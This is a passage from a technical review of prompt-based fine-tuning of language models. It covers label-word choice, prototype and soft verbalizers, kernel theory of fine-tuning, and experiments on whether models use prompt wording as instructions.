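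In *Prototypical Verbalizer for Prompt-based Few-shot Tuning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared soft verbalizers with hand-picked words. They initialized the soft vectors randomly and fine-tuned them together with the rest of the model. They also tested their own method, which builds each class vector from a prototype, a central point among the class's training examples. The table gives mean accuracy over three runs on AG's News and on FewNERD, which has 66 fine-grained types of named entity, such as "director" and "author".

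| Task | Examples per class | Hand-picked words | Soft verbalizer | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 1 | 76.7% | 49.8% | 64.2% |
| AG's News | 4 | 84.7% | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| AG's News | 16 | 84.7% | 80.6% | 84.5% |
| FewNERD | 1 | 41.7% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| FewNERD | 4 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 48.3% |
| FewNERD | 16 | 61.2% | 58.9% | 61.3% |

With one example per class, the soft verbalizer scored 27 points below hand-picked words on AG's News and 23 points below on FewNERD. With 16, the gaps were four and two points. On Yahoo the gap shrank from 27.5 points to less than one, partly because the score for hand-picked words fell by five points between 8 and 16 examples. The exception is DBPedia, where the soft verbalizer came within three points of hand-picked words with eight examples per class, but its score then fell by almost seven points with 16. An unlucky run among the three could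 cause such a drop.

These gaps reflect a shortage of updates as well as examples. On the topic tasks, Cui and colleagues trained for five passes with two examples per update. With one example per class, AG's News has only four training texts, so the soft vectors received ten updates. *Effective Structured Prompting by Meta-Learning and Representative Verbalizer* (2023) shows that after five updates on 25 examples from five classes, the vectors that WARP learned did not line up with the hidden states of their classes. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional vectors, which can distort distances, but vectors that start at random positions would probably need more than five updates.

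Prototypes avoid much of this delay. Cui and colleagues take the hidden state at the blank for each training text and convert it to a list of 128 numbers. They train the conversion to place texts of the same class close together, and they train a prototype to lie at the centre of each class. The model then assigns a new text to the class with the most similar prototype. Gradient updates to the label-word vectors have a related effect, but they move w_a − w_b toward the difference between the class averages in small steps.

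Even a plain average of each class's examples worked well as its prototype. With two examples per class on AG's News, this gave 73.4 percent accuracy, compared with 56.4 for the soft verbalizer and 77.3 for fully trained prototypes. The soft verbalizer therefore failed to use much of the information in the examples. But hand-picked words, which add information the examples lack, still reached 81.1 percent, and with one example per class they beat the prototypes by more than 12 points.

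Cui and colleagues also fed the model every word in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which words scored highest for each prototype. With one example per class, the top words for sports included "Steelers", "Raptors", "Knicks" and "Dodgers", all names of teams in North American leagues. With 16 examples, they included "ball", "baseball", "Fifa" and "Sports". The prototype learned from a single sports story represented something close to "North American teams", and further stories broadened it to the whole topic, which the label word "sports" covers from the start.

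Mistakes in the training labels can also reduce accuracy more when the class vectors come entirely from the data. With eight examples per class on AG's News, three wrong labels out of 32 lowered accuracy by 11.7 points with the soft verbalizer and by 4.4 with prototypes. With 16 per class, three wrong labels lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 3.2 points, respectively. Cui and colleagues did not report the same test for hand-picked words, so it is uncertain how much a meaningful word would reduce these losses.

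The advantage of prototypes over soft vectors may depend on the set-up. When Cui and colleagues froze the language model on AG's News, prototypes did much better than soft vectors with few examples. They also overtook hand-picked words in the frozen model after two examples per class, so the model's hidden states must already have separated the topics fairly well. *Eliciting Knowledge from Pretrained Language Models for Prototypical Prompt Verbalizer* (2022), which used a different kind of prototype on Yahoo, found that soft vectors were easier to train than prototypes when the model was frozen, unless the prototypes had their own round of pretraining.

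Random class vectors don't always need more examples than words do. In *PERFECT*, Karimi Mahabadi, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2022) froze RoBERTa-large and trained only small added modules, called adapters, and new label vectors. They used 16 training examples per class and another 16 to choose settings. Averaged over six single-sentence tasks, accuracy was 81.6 percent when the label vectors started at random and 81.1 percent when they started as copies of the vectors for hand-picked words. On SST-2, the scores were 90.7 and 90.9 percent, respectively.

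Random label vectors work in PERFECT partly because it uses them only during training. To classify a new text, it compares the hidden state at the blank with the average hidden state of each class, so a poorly placed label vector can do less harm. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning a whole model requires a very small learning rate, which slows the training of label words. PERFECT avoids this by keeping its label vectors separate from the frozen model. The six tasks cover sentiment, subjectivity and question types, but not entailment. On sentiment, "cat" and "dog" had already performed almost as well as meaningful words, so the result doesn't show that random vectors would do as well on entailment with so few examples.

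### Which weights change

The label-word vectors don't have to change. Panigrahi and colleagues kept the input word vectors and the output layer fixed during prompt-based fine-tuning, and reported that fixing RoBERTa's output layer worked as well as training it. Training therefore changed only the layers that compute the hidden state.

Logan and colleagues restricted training much further, changing only the bias terms. These are constants that each layer adds to its results, and they make up about 0.1 percent of RoBERTa-large's parameters. The label-word vectors did not change. With 16 examples per class, bias-only training averaged 72.6 over eight tasks, compared with 72.1 for training all the weights. It scored higher on MNLI (69.3 versus 66.5 percent) but lower on RTE (64.9 versus 68.8 percent).

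Both results are for informative label words, whose vectors already suit their classes. The calculation suggests that a model with a fixed output layer should still be able to learn with arbitrary words, because the gradient on h depends on w_a − w_b, which is not zero for "cat" and "dog", and the layers below can adjust in response. It is an open question how many more examples this would take than training every weight.

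To find out where the learning takes place, Panigrahi and colleagues looked for a small set of weights that could be copied from the fine-tuned model into the original one to reproduce most of the new ability. Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 percent of the model, were enough. With 4,096 training examples per class, the model with the copied weights scored an average of 91.3 on single-sentence tasks and 80.9 on two-sentence tasks, compared with 92 and 84.3 for the complete fine-tuned model. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, copying a random set of the same size left accuracy at chance. For most tasks, the useful weights were mainly in the middle layers, well below the output layer.

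The search for these weights was itself a kind of training, since it selected the ones that gave the lowest loss on the task. The result also depended on the training algorithm. With the widely used AdamW, Panigrahi and colleagues found such a small set only when they added a penalty for changing the weights during training. So fine-tuning can concentrate its useful changes in a few thousand weights, but it doesn't always.

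The copied weights also provide evidence that one training set can support different rules. On QNLI, the complete fine-tuned model reached 88.0 percent and the model with only the copied weights reached 84.7. When Panigrahi and colleagues tested both on SNLI pairs labelled as entailment or contradiction, the complete model scored 62.1 percent and the other 80.1. The complete model had probably also learned features that worked on QNLI's questions and answers but misled it on pairs of statements. Test accuracy on QNLI did not reveal this, and it would not show whether two models had learned different rules if they reached the same score, one with "yes" and "no" and the other with "cat" and "dog".

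## The kernel theory of fine-tuning and what it says about label words

A training step on one text also changes a model's scores on other texts. Kernel theory describes these changes with a measure of similarity between texts, and under certain conditions that measure predicts the result of fine-tuning without any training. Malladi and colleagues proved that prompt-based fine-tuning meets the conditions if a wide enough pretrained model would already solve the task. A model can't already solve a task whose label words are random names, so the proof doesn't cover that case, though training may still succeed. Random names reduce performance least on MNLI, which Malladi and colleagues found the theory describes poorly even with ordinary label words.

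### Measuring similarity with gradients

Let z be the score of one label word minus the score of the other. For a given text, the gradient of z lists how fast z changes as each weight in the model changes. The kernel of two texts is the inner product of their gradients at the pretrained weights:

> K(x, x′) = ∇z(x) · ∇z(x′)

Suppose a model has only three weights, and the gradients for texts A, B and C are (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Then K(A, A) is 5, K(A, B) is 3 and K(A, C) is 0. A training step that raises z on A adds a small multiple of A's gradient to the weights. If the multiple is 0.05, z rises by 0.25 on A and 0.15 on B, and stays the same on C. A and B are similar under the kernel because z depends on the same weights for both. RoBERTa-base, the model in these experiments, has 125 million weights, so each text's gradient has 125 million entries.

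Jacot and colleagues introduced this measure, the neural tangent kernel, in 2018 to study extremely wide networks that start from random weights. Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to pretrained models. They say that training shows kernel behaviour if two conditions hold:

- **Linearization:** the change in the model's output at each step is close to what the gradient predicts, with no important curvature.
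- **Fixed features:** the gradient for each text stays close to what it was before training.

Under both conditions, every training step adds a multiple of one fixed kernel value to the score of a text x. After training on n texts, the score is therefore the starting score z₀ plus a weighted sum:

> z(x) = z₀(x) + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

Kernel regression can find the weights α directly, without updating the language model. The theory is meant for fine-tuning, which changes the model much less than pretraining does. It doesn't describe pretraining, because a model that starts from random weights has to change its features a great deal to become useful.

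### Natural tasks

Whether fine-tuning is a small adjustment depends on how wrong the model is at the start. Malladi and colleagues measure this error with the output derivative, the rate at which the loss changes as the model's output changes. With two classes, its size is 1 − p(correct class), which also sets the strength of each training step.

In the kernel theory, a task is natural if the output derivative approaches zero on every example as the pretrained model's width, the length of its hidden state, grows. An infinitely wide model would therefore solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning. The idea comes from a 2021 paper by Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, which explains why prompts help left-to-right models classify without training but doesn't cover fine-tuning. The task includes the prompt, so classifying film reviews could be natural with the label words "great" and "terrible"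 but not with "cat" and "dog". A task that uses a new, randomly initialized head is never natural.

According to the theorem, prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour as width goes to infinity, given some technical conditions on the network. A simple three-layer network in the paper's appendix illustrates why. One training step changes the output by a linear part, proportional to the output derivative, and a curved part, proportional to the square of that derivative. If the derivative falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the linear part shrinks tenfold and the curved part a hundredfold. The derivative is small when the model is already nearly right, so the linear part is then almost the whole change.

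No real model is infinitely wide, so Malladi and colleagues made a rough check by comparing RoBERTa-base (768 numbers per hidden state) with RoBERTa-large (1,024). On a natural task, the wider model should have a smaller output derivative.

| Task | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| CR (sentiment of product reviews) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| MR (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
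| Subj (subjective or objective) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| RTE (entailment) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The derivative drops clearly only on MR, and it rises on Subj and QQP. RoBERTa-large also has more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. Still, these numbers give little support to the assumption that the tasks are natural.

### Tests on 14 tasks

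The more informative tests check whether the kernel predicts what fine-tuning does. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks, with 16 and 64 examples per class and five random draws of examples. They counted the kernel as solving a task if kernel regression reached at least 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's score. They counted a task as showing linearization if a linear approximation of the fine-tuned model recovered at least half of the improvement from training. They counted it as showing fixed features if the entries of the kernel changed by less than twice their original size on average, which is a lenient standard for "fixed". They chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

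The kernel reportedly solved 12 of the 14 tasks consistently, and eight of those showed kernel behaviour. The count of 12 may be slightly high, because with plain gradient descent the average scores on TREC (question types), MNLI and SNLI all fall below the 90 percent threshold, which leaves 11 tasks.

The linear approximation worked very well on film reviews (SST-2) and badly on three-way entailment (MNLI). On SST-2, accuracy was 79.0 percent before fine-tuning. With 64 examples per class, the approximation reached 88.6 percent and the fine-tuned model 89.3. On MNLI, accuracy was 48.1 percent before fine-tuning, 55.1 with the approximation and 67.9 with fine-tuning, so the approximation captured only about a third of the improvement. With 16 examples per class, the approximation did worse on MNLI than the model before fine-tuning.

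Malladi and colleagues also computed kernels for models with a head. They first trained the head alone, with the rest of the model frozen, so these models did not start from random class vectors. The table gives accuracy for fine-tuning with plain gradient descent and for the matching kernel:

| Task | Examples per class | Prompt, fine-tuned | Prompt, kernel | Head, fine-tuned | Head, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
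| SST-2 | 64 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| SST-2 | 512 | 92.0% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| MNLI | 64 | 68.7% | 60.4% | 50.0% | 42.6% |
| MNLI | 512 | 78.4% | 67.4% | 77.8% | 57.6% |
| RTE | 64 | 68.9% | 66.5% | 53.6% | 50.0% |
| RTE | 512 | 76.3% | 74.2% | 70.9% | 55.7% |

Kernels computed with a prompt did better than those computed without one in every comparison. Malladi and colleagues conclude that a meaningful prompt is crucial for the kernel to do well. But fine-tuning itself depended much less on the prompt once there was enough data. With 512 examples per class on MNLI, the model with a head and no prompt came within a point of the prompted model, although its kernel was ten points worse than the prompted model's kernel. It also beat its own kernel by 20 points, so it must have learned a great deal by changing its features, which a fixed kernel can't represent.

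The same thing happened when they made the SST-2 prompt less natural by removing the pattern and putting the blank directly after the review, still with "great" and "terrible" as the label words. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuned accuracy fell only from 89.0 to 88.1 percent, while the kernel's accuracy fell from 88.3 to 78.3 percent.

None of these experiments used deliberately uninformative label words. The closest one used patterns and label words from the automatic search by Gao, Fisch and Chen, and the kernel's performance mostly stayed close to the fine-tuned model's. That search selects words that already separate the classes, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with random label words.

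### Label words that make a task unnatural

If the label words were "cat" and "dog", widening a pretrained model would only improve its estimate of which animal belongs in the blank, not its prediction of whether a review is favourable. On a balanced task, a pair whose scores carry no information about the class has an average output derivative of at least 0.5, however wide the model is. Widening makes the result worse for reversed words, because if the derivative for "great" and "terrible" goes to zero, the derivative for the reversed pair goes to one.

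The theorem therefore does not guarantee kernel behaviour for arbitrary label words. The main statement gives only a sufficient condition, so an unnatural task might still show kernel behaviour. According to the appendix, however, fine-tuning will not show it without the assumption if the model learned features during pretraining, as useful language models do. This does not imply that training fails. Pretraining succeeds without kernel behaviour, and so did fine-tuning with a head on MNLI.

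In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and derive an upper bound on how far the fine-tuned model can drift from its linear approximation. The bound contains one term proportional to the starting error and another proportional to its square, so doubling the error raises the bound between two and four times. Arbitrary words therefore leave more room for training to depart from the kernel, although the actual departure could be small.

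Their experiments, mostly on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, suggest that restricting how far the weights move reduces accuracy only slightly on an easy task. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6 to 91.2 percent. The gap between the model and its linear approximation fell much less, from 2.79 to 2.30. They did not vary the label words.

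### The kernel with different label words

The gradient formulas for two label words show exactly where those words enter the kernel. Let d be the difference between the two label-word vectors, h the hidden state at the blank, and J the table of how h changes with the weights below it. If the output vectors are separate from the input word table, then:

> K(x, x′) = 2 h · h′ + (Jᵀd) · (J′ᵀd)

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) splits the kernel of a model with a head in the same way. The first term depends only on the pretrained hidden states, so it is the same for every pair of label words. The second depends on d, so two texts can be more or less similar under "cat" and "dog" than under "yes" and "no".

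Reversing a pair of label words changes d to −d. Since d appears twice in the second term, the minus signs cancel and the kernel stays the same. Under kernel behaviour, using "no" instead of "yes" for entailment therefore changes only the starting scores.

Those starting scores matter less as the training data covers more of the test texts. Suppose there is one training text, and the test text belongs to the same class and has the same starting score z₀. Let s be K(x, x₁) divided by K(x₁, x₁), a measure of how similar the two texts are. If kernel regression fits the training text to a target of 4, the test text ends at:

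> z(x) = z₀ + s × (4 − z₀) = (1 − s) × z₀ + s × 4

| Label words | Starting score | Score after training, s = 0.5 | Score after training, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Arbitrary | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Reversed | −2 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

The final score is a weighted average of the starting score and the target. The informative pair keeps a large lead when the test text only weakly matches a training example, but almost none when the match is close. A larger training set is more likely to contain a close match for any given test text, so the gap should shrink as examples are added, as it did in the experiments with random names. The middle row assumes that arbitrary words have the same kernel as informative ones, which may not be true. If the kernel for arbitrary words separates the classes less well, they will lag further behind.

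On RTE, the average output derivative for "Yes" and "No" in RoBERTa-base is 0.48, barely better than the 0.50 of a pair with equal scores on every text. By that measure, informative words start with almost no advantage, yet random names needed about 404 more examples than ordinary words. A better kernel for "yes" and "no" could explain that delay, but not why ALBERT, with 32 examples, scored 22 points higher with "yes" and "no" than with the same words reversed, because both orders have the same kernel.

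The 22-point gap could still arise because a general bias towards one word hides useful starting scores, or because training departs from kernel behaviour. The evidence comes from two models with different patterns, so it is too indirect to decide between these explanations. It does show that the average starting error poorly predicts how much label words matter.

Kernel behaviour doesn't predict where arbitrary label words do well either. They did less harm on MNLI, where the kernel failed, than on RTE, where it came close to fine-tuning. These are only two tasks, and the kernel tests used RoBERTa-base with at most 512 examples per class, whereas Le Scao and Rush used RoBERTa-large and went up to the full datasets. But the comparison is enough to reject the simple idea that arbitrary words do well only where a fixed kernel describes training.

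Malladi and colleagues suggest that MNLI isn't natural because "Maybe" makes an ungrammatical link between a premise and a hypothesis, but they also admit that entailment is odd in general. They call it a "deeper mystery" that, before fine-tuning, the model does much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel does badly, and is near chance on RTE, where the kernel does well.

### Fitting the output layer first

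In 2022, Kumar and colleagues proposed a different theory, that fine-tuning from a random head distorts useful pretrained features because the early updates adjust the features to suit class vectors that are still wrong. Their remedy is to train only the head first, which is called linear probing, and then fine-tune the whole model.

Tomihari and Sato used the kernel to work out why this helps. In their approximation, the change in a text's hidden state is proportional to the starting errors on the training texts and to the size of the output weights. Linear probing reduces the errors but also makes the output weights much larger, from 0.95 to 24.8 on CB with RoBERTa-base. Doubling the output weights doubles the effect of a training step on the hidden states and quadruples the resulting effect on the scores, so the same change in score takes only half as much change in the hidden states.

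On CB, kernel regression reached 79.8 percent test accuracy with the usual starting head and 86.3 percent after linear probing. When Tomihari and Sato scaled up the output weights by hand, the hidden states changed less, as the formula predicts. The formula treats fine-tuning as a single pass through the data in the kernel regime, so it describes the beginning of training better than the end.

Informative label words resemble an already fitted head. The model starts with smaller errors, at least on sentiment, so training should change its features less. If this is why informative words help, researchers could get much of the benefit with random label words by training only those words' vectors first and then the whole model, but nobody has reported testing this.

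Malladi and colleagues' results suggest that linear probing might not recover all the accuracy that prompting gives. Their models with a head had already gone through linear probing, yet on SST-2 with 64 examples per class the kernel reached 77.7 percent, compared with 89.2 for the prompted model. Fitting an output layer at the front marker did not make up for losing the blank and its word vectors, whereas using random names as label words would at least keep the blank.

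### Evidence from larger models

Calculating gradients for every training text takes a lot of compute, so direct tests of kernel behaviour have mostly used small models, and the evidence from larger models is indirect.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, replaced prompt-based fine-tuning with kernel regression, which takes less compute. They wanted to score each training example by how much it helps on average when added to different subsets of the data, which would normally require a huge number of training runs. With BERT and 500 training examples, the kernel's scores correlated with scores from actual fine-tuning at 0.70 on SST-2 and 0.78 on RTE. They then applied the method to Llama 2, where it found deliberately mislabelled examples earlier than rival methods. A kernel that can do this must capture something real about how the model learns, but the Llama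 2 experiments did not measure linearization or fixed features.

The most recent measurement comes from Kowsher and Chen (2026), who found in *Where You Backpropagate Matters* that the average weight drift in LLaMA-3-8B stayed below 0.011 in every parameter group during fine-tuning. They took this as evidence that kernel theory applies. Small drift is expected under the theory but isn't sufficient to show that it applies, because billions of small changes can still add up to a large change in the gradients. Kowsher and Chen treat the theory as a guide for designing experiments, not as an exact description of training.

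Their paper also estimates how many gradient directions carry most of the signal when training acts through a single position in the text. The estimate was between 1.5 and 5.2 for every model they tested, from 125 million to 8 billion parameters. If the same holds at the blank, a model might learn quickly with a pair of label words when one of those few directions separates the classes, and slowly when none does. This could help explain why some arbitrary pairs do so much better than others, but the experiments did not compare label words.

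### An experiment to separate the explanations

Arbitrary words could slow learning because of their starting scores, because of their kernel, or because the model has to change its features more. Researchers could separate these causes by subtracting each text's starting score from its score throughout training and testing, so that every pair of label words starts at zero on every text.

Under kernel behaviour, "yes" and "no" would now give the same results in either order, because both orders have the same kernel and the same starting scores. Any gap between the two orders would measure the departure from kernel behaviour. If that gap were close to zero, any difference between the results for "yes" and "no" and those for a pair of random names would come from the pairs' different kernels. If all the gaps vanished, the starting scores would explain the whole advantage of informative words.

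Kernel regression with random names would add a second check and take little compute time. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues needed 63 seconds to compute a kernel from 32 SST-2 examples, compared with 794 seconds to fine-tune the model. Running both methods on MNLI, RTE and SST-2 with increasing amounts of data would show whether the kernel with names improves along with the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning with names catches up on MNLI but the kernel does not, the model must be changing its features to make up for the missing meaning, much as the model with a head did with 512 examples per class.

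## What the rest of the prompt contributes, and whether models read it

A prompt whose label words are random names usually still beats a new output layer. On MNLI it kept nearly all of the ordinary prompt's advantage over the new layer, but on RTE it did worse than the new layer. The advantage that remains with random names must come from other parts of the method.

Apart from its label words, a prompt may help because it adds no random weights, which can distort useful pretrained features early in training. The blank may also help, because pretraining has already taught the model to combine information from the surrounding text at that position. The wording of the pattern could help too, by describing the task.

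### Random weights and a familiar blank

Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, tested random weights and the blank separately. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on full datasets, where a prompt and a head reach similar accuracy on ordinary texts (82.0 and 80.6 percent on BoolQ). On BoolQ texts altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones to fool the model, the prompted model scored 42.9 percent and the model with a head scored 28.2 percent.

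Random weights explained part of this difference. Adding some to the prompted model sharply reduced its robustness, and removing a layer of 768 × 768 random weights from the other model's head made that model more robust. Having a blank to fill in also helped, but only because of pretraining. When Raman and colleagues started from models that had not been pretrained, the two methods were about equally robust. Replacing the label words with random ones such as "jack" and "jill" left the gain from prompting much the same. Le Scao's Hugging Face article had left open whether prompted models react differently to adversarial texts, and these results show that they do, even when the label words are names.

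This result concerns robustness rather than learning from fewer examples, so it explains the data advantage only by analogy. The prompted models also averaged their scores over several patterns, which by itself made them more robust. People classified the altered texts 11 percent less accurately than the originals, so some alterations had probably changed the correct answer.

A comparison by Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel suggests that the blank and the pattern don't always help once the class vectors are random. With RoBERTa-large, newly added random tokens at a blank averaged 1.9 points more than a head. With RoBERTa-base, the head scored 4.5 points higher, at 70.4 percent against 65.9. Unlike these tokens, first names have pretrained vectors, which may be why they did so much better than a head on MNLI, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

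### Removing the pattern

Logan and colleagues measured what the prompt's wording adds by removing it. Their null prompt contains only the input texts and a blank. For entailment, the blank goes between the premise and the hypothesis. They kept informative label words and trained on 16 examples per class. The scores below are accuracies, except for CB, MRPC and QQP, which use F1.

| Task | RoBERTa: head | RoBERTa: empty pattern | RoBERTa: hand-written pattern | ALBERT: head | ALBERT: empty pattern | ALBERT: hand-written pattern |
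|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 51.0 | 59.9 | 63.9 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 73.5 |
| CB | 74.3 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 56.5 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| MNLI | 39.4 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 36.0 | 58.2 | 65.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 77.8 | 76.1 | 74.1 | 76.9 | 78.5 | 75.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 58.2 | 65.8 | 57.4 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| QQP (same question or not) | 61.9 | 65.9 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 59.9 |
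| RTE | 54.5 | 54.6 | 68.8 | 54.1 | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| SST-2 | 72.9 | 83.8 | 92.6 | 62.9 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| Average | 61.3 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 58.1 | 70.0 | 74.2 |

The empty pattern, which has no wording, kept on average about four fifths of the prompt's lead over the head with RoBERTa and three quarters with ALBERT, but the result varied by task. ALBERT lost almost 20 points on BoolQ without the words "Question" and "Answer" and finished level with the head. RoBERTa lost its whole lead on RTE.

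The RTE result is weaker evidence for the value of wording than it appears, because the hand-written pattern contains no words, only a question mark, a comma and a separator marker. RoBERTa scored 14.2 points lower with the empty pattern when Logan and colleagues trained all its weights, but no lower when they trained only the bias terms (65.4 percent with the empty pattern, 64.9 with the hand-written one). The input carried the same information under both training methods, so the loss probably came from training all the weights on so few examples.

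The hand-written patterns also had an advantage, because they came from earlier papers and had already been refined. When Logan and colleagues wrote one pattern per task by intuition and never adjusted it, the results were noticeably worse. With RoBERTa, the empty patterns were best on more tasks than these unrefined ones were.

Perez, Kiela and Cho, in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that prompts seem to be worth many examples partly because researchers use many examples to choose them. They gave GPT-type models five in-context examples and had them complete factual statements. Prompts chosen with only those five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best available prompt. This criticism applies less to Le Scao and Rush, who tried all of PET's patterns and found that the choice rarely mattered, although those patterns came from earlier work.

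Finally, Logan and colleagues both removed the pattern and replaced the label words with random tokens, which left only the blank and the pretrained output layer. This setup still significantly outperformed the head on three tasks with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT, so the blank and the output layer must provide some benefit of their own, although not on every task.

### Five kinds of pattern

Webson and Pavlick kept "yes" and "no" as the label words and varied the rest of the wording. Some of their patterns contain the right question. Others contain a related question, an unrelated question, or an irrelevant remark, and empty patterns add no words. They trained T0 as well as ALBERT. T0 had already been instruction-tuned on more than 60 datasets, none of them about entailment. The table gives median accuracies on RTE for the 3-billion-parameter version of T0.

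| Kind of pattern | Text added to the two sentences | ALBERT, 32 examples | ALBERT, 128 examples | T0, 32 examples | T0, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that | 70.2% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as | 65.2% | 77.4% | 74.9% | 82.0% |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? | 70.8% | 78.0% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
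| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. | 72.9% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| Empty | none | 63.2% | 73.3% | 69.7% | 72.4% |

Irrelevant patterns worked as well as instructive ones. The small differences between them went in both directions, and none was statistically significant. Misleading questions sometimes slowed learning, but not consistently, since ALBERT did worse with the moderately misleading ones and T0 with the extreme ones. Webson and Pavlick also found instructive and irrelevant patterns equally effective on ANLI, a much harder entailment dataset. After 1,024 examples, ALBERT reached a median of 55.6 percent with either kind and 49.9 percent with empty patterns.

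The results for T5, the model from which T0 was made, are less clear. The 3-billion-parameter version, given 128 examples, had a median of 80.0 percent with instructive patterns and 74.7 percent with irrelevant ones. The means differed by only three points, and Webson and Pavlick found no significant difference for this model. Still, one would expect a gap like this if instructions helped a little.

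Webson and Pavlick found that empty patterns performed far worse than the rest, whereas Logan and colleagues call them competitive. Most of the disagreement comes from the position of the blank. Webson and Pavlick combined six arrangements for ALBERT, including some with the hypothesis first or the blank at the start. With the arrangement that Logan and colleagues used for entailment, which puts the blank between the two sentences, ALBERT learned nearly as fast after 32 examples as it did with the average instructive pattern. T0 can't use that arrangement because it gives its answer after the whole input, so its empty patterns run the two sentences together.

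Some of the prompt's remaining effect comes from punctuation. Webson and Pavlick point out that PET's entailment patterns are basically empty patterns with punctuation. When they put the hypothesis first and the blank in the middle, ALBERT learned poorly without punctuation, but with PET's punctuation it learned as fast as it did from an instruction. So a pattern can help without describing the task, by marking where one text ends and another begins.

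Webson and Pavlick paired every kind of pattern with arbitrary and reversed label words, but only on small training sets. Logan and colleagues tested empty patterns with random tokens on 16 examples per class. Le Scao and Rush used names as label words on full datasets, but always with a sensible pattern. None of these studies combined arbitrary label words with an empty or irrelevant pattern on thousands of examples, so it is uncertain whether names would reduce performance on MNLI so little if the pattern were also meaningless.

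### Do models use prompts as instructions?

Webson and Pavlick argue from these results that models probably don't use prompts the way people use instructions. A clear question helps people learn faster because they understand it, so they should learn more slowly from a remark about zoning. A model that learns equally fast from both is presumably not relying on that kind of understanding.

Webson and Pavlick did not test people on these patterns, and even the irrelevant ones contain clues to the task. The hypothesis is in quotation marks with a question mark after it, and the possible answers are "yes" and "no", so a person might well guess that the task is to check the quoted statement against the premise.

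When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, accuracy with irrelevant patterns fell substantially for ALBERT and T0, while accuracy with instructive patterns did not change significantly. Apparently an instructive phrase such as "Are we justified in saying that" made up for the missing marks in a way that an irrelevant remark about zoning could not. For T5, removing the marks made no difference with irrelevant patterns and even helped with instructive ones. So for ALBERT and T0, irrelevant patterns work as well as instructions only when the punctuation already presents the hypothesis as a question.

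Webson and Pavlick also consider whether the models were too poor at the task to benefit from an instruction. A model that can't judge entailment will do badly however clear the instruction is. This is a good objection to the results before training, when most models scored only slightly above chance, but a weaker one for ALBERT after training on 128 examples, when it classified more than three quarters of the pairs correctly. Even then, ALBERT might have relied on shortcuts, in which case a description of the real task would have helped it little.

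A model could also understand an instruction and fail to comply with it. Webson and Pavlick reply that if models ignored the patterns, every kind of pattern would give the same result, but the results differ. This rules out complete indifference to the added text, but it doesn't show that the models respond to its meaning, because they could be reacting to its punctuation or to the position of the sentences.

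#### T0++ before training

The clearest evidence that a model can use an instruction comes from T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version of T0 trained on more datasets. It was the only model whose accuracy before fine-tuning differed significantly between all the kinds of pattern. The averages below come from Webson and Pavlick's results for individual patterns before fine-tuning and their means after fine-tuning on 16 examples.

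| Model | Instructive, no training | Irrelevant, no training | Instructive, 16 examples | Irrelevant, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion parameters | 65.7% | 60.5% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| T0, 11 billion parameters | 75.7% | 63.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| T0++, 11 billion parameters | 82.4% | 57.7% | 83.2% | 82.1% |

Before training, T0++ was almost 25 points more accurate with a proper instruction than with an irrelevant pattern. After training on 16 examples, the difference was one point. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy with instructions, so the instruction had already provided nearly everything that the examples later provided when the pattern was irrelevant. Nearly equal accuracy after training therefore does not show that T0++ made no use of the instruction's meaning.

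This reply works less well for ALBERT. With only four examples, its median was already higher with irrelevant patterns (63.0 percent) than with instructive ones (58.3), so instructive patterns had no early advantage that later training could hide. The patterns could still differ in how many passes through the data the model needs. Webson and Pavlick trained most models for 30 passes and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, which would conceal such a difference.

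T0++ also did not reliably follow instructions. With the pattern "Is this grammatically correct?" it scored 77.6 percent before training, slightly more than with "Are we justified in saying". All the texts are grammatical, so a model that answered the question as asked would say "yes" every time and score 52.7 percent. Webson and Pavlick take the higher score as a sign that the model was not following the instruction.

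Other results fit better with the model answering the question as written. A model that correctly answered "no" to "Is this French?" for every pair would score 47.3 percent, and T0++ scored 48.4. T0++ may have been doing this, although a model that guessed would get a similar score. It seems to have followed some misleading questions and treated others as if they were about entailment. A person who had just answered hundreds of entailment questions might also do that, but T0++ had seen none in its training.

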